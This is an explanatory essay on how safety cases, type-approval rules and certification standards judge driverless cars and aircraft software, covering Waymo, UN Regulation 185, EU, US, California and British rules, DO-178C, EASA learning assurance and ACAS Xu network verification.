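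Waymo's columns for limitations and rejected alternatives are a response to this problem. Favarò and colleagues add that the people who wrote the safety case did not develop the test methods it describes, and that another reviewer looks for bias. All of these people work at Waymo. In November 2025, Waymo announced that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, had audited the programme (Waymo, 2025). TÜV SÜD reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that Waymo follows industry guidance on managing a safety case. The audit is useful evidence about the process, but a good process can still produce a false claim. Waymo finished correcting the school-bus fault in the same month that it announced the audit.

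Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions definitions of safety that assume a "given" environment, because real environments change and nobody can define them completely. Indicators partly address this problem, but they can detect only changes that somebody has thought to measure.

Quantifying a safety argument does not necessarily help. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for vehicles, gives the example of combining rough guesses such as "about 60%" into an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%. It also cites some evidence that the usual tree notation encourages confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) ran an experiment on whether the notation affects the argument's structure, which is a narrower question than whether the argument is right.

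There is little good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They add that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or justify their cost. Graydon and Holloway make a similar point about software standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. Aviation software has a good record, but little is known about how much the standards contributed to it. Companies also keep most safety cases confidential, which is one reason *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* studied one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider instead of a commercial product.

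Investigators could gather better evidence from recalls. For each recall, an investigator with access to the safety case could check whether the failure contradicted a claim in it, what evidence supported that claim, and whether an indicator monitored it. If the case made no claim about school buses, for example, its writers missed a hazard. Otherwise, the investigator could find out whether the fault lay in the evidence or in an untested assumption.

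## How approval rules for cars and aircraft divide analysis from testing

US federal law did not require Waymo to write a safety case, but makers of driverless cars will soon need one in much of the world, because safety cases are central to two sets of rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026.

The forum adopted largely the same technical requirements twice because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These members must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, which is called type approval, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. A GTR is a template that is not binding until a country writes it into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation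 and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Twelve members, including the United States and China, voted for GTR 26 and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) in GlobalAutoRegs' online index of UN vehicle documents.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave members six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

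### What Regulation 185 requires

The regulation requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Under a proposed text for the official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach would be presumed better. Different manufacturers could therefore choose driver models that brake later or earlier than real people do, and the approval authority has to decide whether each model is acceptable.

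A manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life. Auditors check these procedures. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and drives on real roads.

The safety case has to show that the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to show this. The manufacturer chooses the metric, and that choice greatly affects how many tests are needed. Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, such as rain, light and road type, and each can take four values. A manufacturer that counts each value separately can reach 100% coverage with four tests. Covering every pair of values takes a few dozen, and covering every combination takes more than a million.

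Under the regulation, assessors must judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests, so road miles count, but there is no minimum number of them. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the paragraph containing this requirement but summarises the regulation as meaning that "miles driven is not evidence". That claim does not appear in any of the paragraphs it quotes.

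*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft GTR, says that simulation tools used in the safety case must be credible and their limits understood. Authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Assessors also run their own tests, called confirmatory tests. Proposals for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, let the assessor choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can lie inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, and the assessor may run them in simulation. If the car has a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the software played a part, the manufacturer must also show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

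The guidance says little about how many tests are enough. For tests of how a system falls back to a safe state, a European Commission proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead encourages manufacturers to justify the number they chose. For tests involving members of the public, another Commission proposal does encourage manufacturers to provide the calculation behind the number of participants.

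After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report serious incidents, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. Authorities also want to spot trouble before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of possible warning signs, using American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash has a more dangerous following distance than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But the recordings are of human drivers, and following distance is bound to shrink just before a rear-end crash. The scores also don't show whether a fleet that often follows closely goes on to have more crashes, which an authority would want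 to know.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

The drafters knowingly departed from the usual way of regulating cars. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 157, which the same forum adopted in 2020, covers only one function, keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, and gives a formula for the cut-ins in which the car must avoid a collision.

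A fixed test makes cars comparable, because two laboratories that send the same car through the same cut-in should get the same result. Two assessors who read the same safety case may disagree about whether it is convincing. Such disagreement matters more than usual under the 1958 agreement, because one country's approval is valid in all the others that apply the regulation. In January 2026 the Swiss representative asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it. Manufacturers can therefore look for a lenient authority, and the other countries have to rely on its judgement.

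Fixed tests also make the assessor less dependent on the manufacturer. A laboratory can run a cut-in test without knowing how the software works. An assessor looking for the weak point in a safety case of several hundred pages needs to know nearly as much about the system as the engineers who wrote the case, and few authorities can hire many people with that knowledge.

Manufacturers can prepare for a published test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. A learned component can become tailored to a test without anyone intending to deceive. If the training data include thousands of versions of the official cut-in test, in which another vehicle moves into the lane ahead, the car may become very good at handling that cut-in without improving at anything else.

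The stronger argument for safety cases is that regulators can't write tests for everything a driverless car does. A short list was enough for Regulation 157 because its cars stay on motorways and keep to their lanes, at first at no more than 60 km/h. A robotaxi also meets school buses, floods and police officers directing traffic, and later designs may work in ways the test writers didn't anticipate. Even the definitions are difficult. In May 2026, experts discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user", and some questioned whether cars should have to respond to insects.

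The confirmatory tests are meant to provide some of the benefits of both. They can't establish that a car is safe. If a car fails in one of every 10,000 relevant situations, an assessor who tries 20 at random will almost certainly see no failure. But the tests are a good check on the manufacturer's evidence. If the manufacturer claims a failure rate of one in 10,000 and the car fails one of the 20 tests, then either the claim is wrong or an event with a probability of about 0.2% has occurred.

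This works only if the manufacturer can't predict the tests. In April 2026 SAE, the automotive engineers' standards body, proposed letting authorities identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them "under agreed upon protocols" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The assessor could also vary the scenarios already tested. The variations are probably more useful, because a manufacturer that has agreed to a protocol knows roughly what the test will involve.

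### Networks that change after approval

The regulation also does not settle how to treat designs in which a single network does all the driving. Japan raised this in October 2026, citing the difficulty of seeing how such a network reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. The difficulty of finding a cause is a problem because the regulation requires a root cause after every test collision. An engineer can trace Uber's failure in Tempe to a rule about tracking history, but the cause of an end-to-end network's mistake may be spread over millions of weights. Japan has proposed a process for considering the question but no requirements yet.

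In the same month, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate the AI in vehicles by examining how the manufacturer manages its data, develops and checks its models, and controls changes to them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposal would not require AI tests for each product or a new approval for every model update.

Approving a company's process for releasing updates is practical because no authority could repeat a full approval every week. But a company with good procedures can still release a bad update. Waymo's release process had twelve criteria and a Safety Board, yet vehicles running its August 2025 software still drove past stopped school buses. Approving the process makes sense only if someone also checks the results on the road soon after each update.

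### The national rules

The table shows the main differences between the rules for driverless cars. "Minimum distance" is the number of miles a company must drive on public roads before it can offer a service.

| Rules | Before release | After release | Who judges | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Audit, safety case, and virtual, track and road tests | Monitoring and incident reports | Type-approval authority | None |
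| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents, audit and tests | Incident reports | Type-approval authority | None |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | None |
| California | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service | Reports, with power to restrict or suspend permits | DMV | 50,000 miles per stage for cars, in a 2025 proposal |
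| Britain | Type approval and a "self-driving test" | Annual review of the fleet, sanctions and independent investigations | Transport secretary | None in the draft principles |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. The original version suggested a goal of no more than one death in 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers could argue for a different measure. At 25 mph, this is one death in 250 million miles, less than half the rate for human drivers in the US. By the rule of three, demonstrating this on the road would take 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars have driven. A manufacturer applying for its first approval can therefore support such a figure only by analysis and simulation.

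The original EU rules also limited the risk by capping sales at 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Like the staged introduction of airliners, a cap lets authorities begin with less confidence, because a mistaken approval affects fewer people.

General requirements need a lot of explaining. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) tried to establish common practices for the EU's approval authorities. Two addenda followed in 2025. The second, from the European Commission (2025), gives guidance on the tests that authorities run themselves and on describing an ODD. The UN forum also received a guidance document for its own rules in November 2026, before Regulation 185 took effect.

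The United States doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. As of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls after cars are sold. In September 2025 it announced three rulemakings to adapt equipment standards, such as those for windscreen wipers and gear displays, to vehicles without manual controls. These rules would not test how well the software drives.

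GTR 26 could change this, but it doesn't have to. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of putting some or all of an adopted GTR into national law. A country that can't do so must explain why in writing. So far NHTSA has started to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and construction zones.

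California's DMV fills part of the gap by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A revision it proposed in 2025 would, unusually, set a minimum test distance. A company would have to drive 50,000 test miles with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before it could move on to the next permit.

Fifty thousand miles is far too short a distance to measure safety. If nobody is injured over that distance, engineers can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, so a test without injuries would rule out only fleets more than about 78 times as dangerous as human drivers. A fleet 20 times as dangerous would still have a 46% chance of injuring nobody. The requirement makes more sense as a minimum amount of exposure. Over 50,000 miles,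 a car will meet most of the common hazards in its area many times, and engineers will see problems such as needless braking if they happen every few hundred miles.

China belongs to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so it doesn't have to accept European approvals. In January 2026 its representative at the UN said China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds "more detailed provisions" to fit its own regulatory system. If those provisions include fixed tests, manufacturers that sell in both China and Europe will have to prepare for both approaches.

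### A driving test for cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to licensing cars the way learner drivers are licensed. A vehicle first needs type approval, for which the government intends to use the UN requirements. It must then pass the "self-driving test", in which the transport secretary decides whether the car can travel "safely and legally" without a person watching the road. After authorisation, the transport secretary must publish a yearly assessment of how the fleet is performing.

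The Act's two aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for judging this, including obeying the law at roadworks, responding to hazards, behaving predictably and following instructions from the emergency services.

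The Department for Transport decided against a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to give significant results soon. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Crash counts also become available too late to help with the first authorisation.

Kalra and Paddock's figures support this decision. By their estimate, a fleet must drive 161 million miles to show that it causes 20% fewer injuries than American drivers. That would take 100 cars more than seven years, running day and night at 25 mph.

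The principles therefore describe behaviour. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests for humans has worked with the vehicle-approval authority to adapt the examiners' framework to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Judging a car's behaviour can reveal faults that counting crashes misses. Waymo's failures at closed lanes and school buses never appeared in its crash rate, but an examiner who had set up a row of cones or a stopped school bus might have failed the car.

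The Department for Transport goes further and expects that a fleet of vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, and that the roads will become safer. This is less certain, because a driving test designed for people may miss a machine's faults. A human driving test takes well under an hour, and it works because people who can handle an ordinary junction usually have the eyesight and common sense to handle an odd one. A network may drive perfectly for an hour and then fail to recognise something that any learner would. The examiner's checklist was written for human weaknesses, so someone has to work out which situations to add for a machine.

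The Department for Transport cites Waymo's results from 56.7 million miles in the United States as evidence that automated cars can reach the standard, but acknowledges that they concern one company abroad. Under its own stricter tenth principle, automated cars should be compared with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in Great Britain, in comparable places and circumstances. As in the United States, no mileage figures exist for such drivers, so their crash rate cannot be calculated.

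### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require each failure that could destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

The number came partly from operating experience. When regulators chose it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one serious accident in 10 million hours from all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

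Butler and Finelli calculated that no test programme could demonstrate very low failure rates, so manufacturers calculate them from the failure rates of individual parts. Engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump fails. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is just as reliable, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, as long as the failures are independent.

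Aviation regulators assess software by how carefully its developers worked. They don't require a failure rate of this kind, which software doesn't have. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must also exercise the code thoroughly. For example, if a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests.

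None of this proves a rate of one in a billion. Regulators accept it because airliners with software developed this way have had a good record, but Graydon and Holloway observed that nobody knows how much of that record is due to the standard.

A trained network can meet many of these objectives without becoming any safer. The program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a loop, and a handful of tests can exercise every line of that loop even if the network is untrained. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

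The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. It keeps the usual process for ordinary software and adds requirements for data and training. Developers must define the operating conditions and show that their data cover them completely and in the right proportions. They keep a separate set of data for testing, check how the trained network performs on inputs that were not in its training data, then check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained.

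Replacing the link between requirement and code with a link between requirement and data is sensible, but it brings back the problem of sample size. By the rule of three, showing that a network misses a runway in fewer than one in a billion images would take 3 billion independent images without a miss, and successive frames from the same landing are not independent.

Learning assurance alone can't show that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures. The rest of the aircraft has to tolerate a neural network's mistakes, whether through a pilot, a second system or a provable checker. EASA's 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not those that act without human oversight.

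EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It contained general specifications, and EASA planned a second proposal to fit them into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Industry has been writing a matching process standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which was still in draft at that time. The draft covers networks that developers train and freeze before use. A car company that updates its networks every few weeks would find this very restrictive.

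### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is close to an ideal case for certifying a neural network. It determines whether an aircraft should turn left or right, gently or sharply, when another aircraft comes near.

The original system uses a lookup table, not a neural network. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, and set a penalty for collisions and a smaller one for needless turns. A computer then filled the table by calculating the best advice for each point on a grid of distances, angles and speeds. Certifiers can inspect any entry and test it in simulated encounters.

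The table for an early prototype took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Together, the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Anyone could compare their outputs with the table's, so these networks had something close to a full specification, unlike a network that recognises pedestrians.

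Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that, under certain conditions, most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. But each proof covers a single piece of advice, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Suppose a network advises a gentle left turn of 1.5 degrees a second, changes to a gentle right turn one second later, and keeps alternating. It satisfies the property because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead.

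In 2022 the computer scientists Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the whole loop, in which the network's advice moves the aircraft and the new position determines the next advice. They worked backwards from positions in which the two aircraft were dangerously close. They calculated where the aircraft could have been a moment earlier and checked whether the network would have given the advice that led from there to the near-collision. Then they repeated the step. To keep the calculation manageable, they rounded positions and speeds to a grid, which they made finer when it was too coarse to prove safety.

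The researchers did not reach a proof. They found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, steered the aircraft into a collision. This happened even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line.

The failure shows that five years of proofs about these networks had left out the property that mattered most. Flight tests couldn't easily have checked that property, because close encounters are rare and nobody would stage thousands of them with real aircraft. The networks were a research prototype, and their failure doesn't mean that the table-based system is unsafe.

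In 2021, engineers from Airbus and several French institutions proposed a design for ACAS Xu in which the network gives the advice wherever a proof shows that it agrees closely enough with the original lookup table. The aircraft carries the table entries for everywhere else. This takes more memory than the networks alone but far less than the full table. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020, uses lookup tables.
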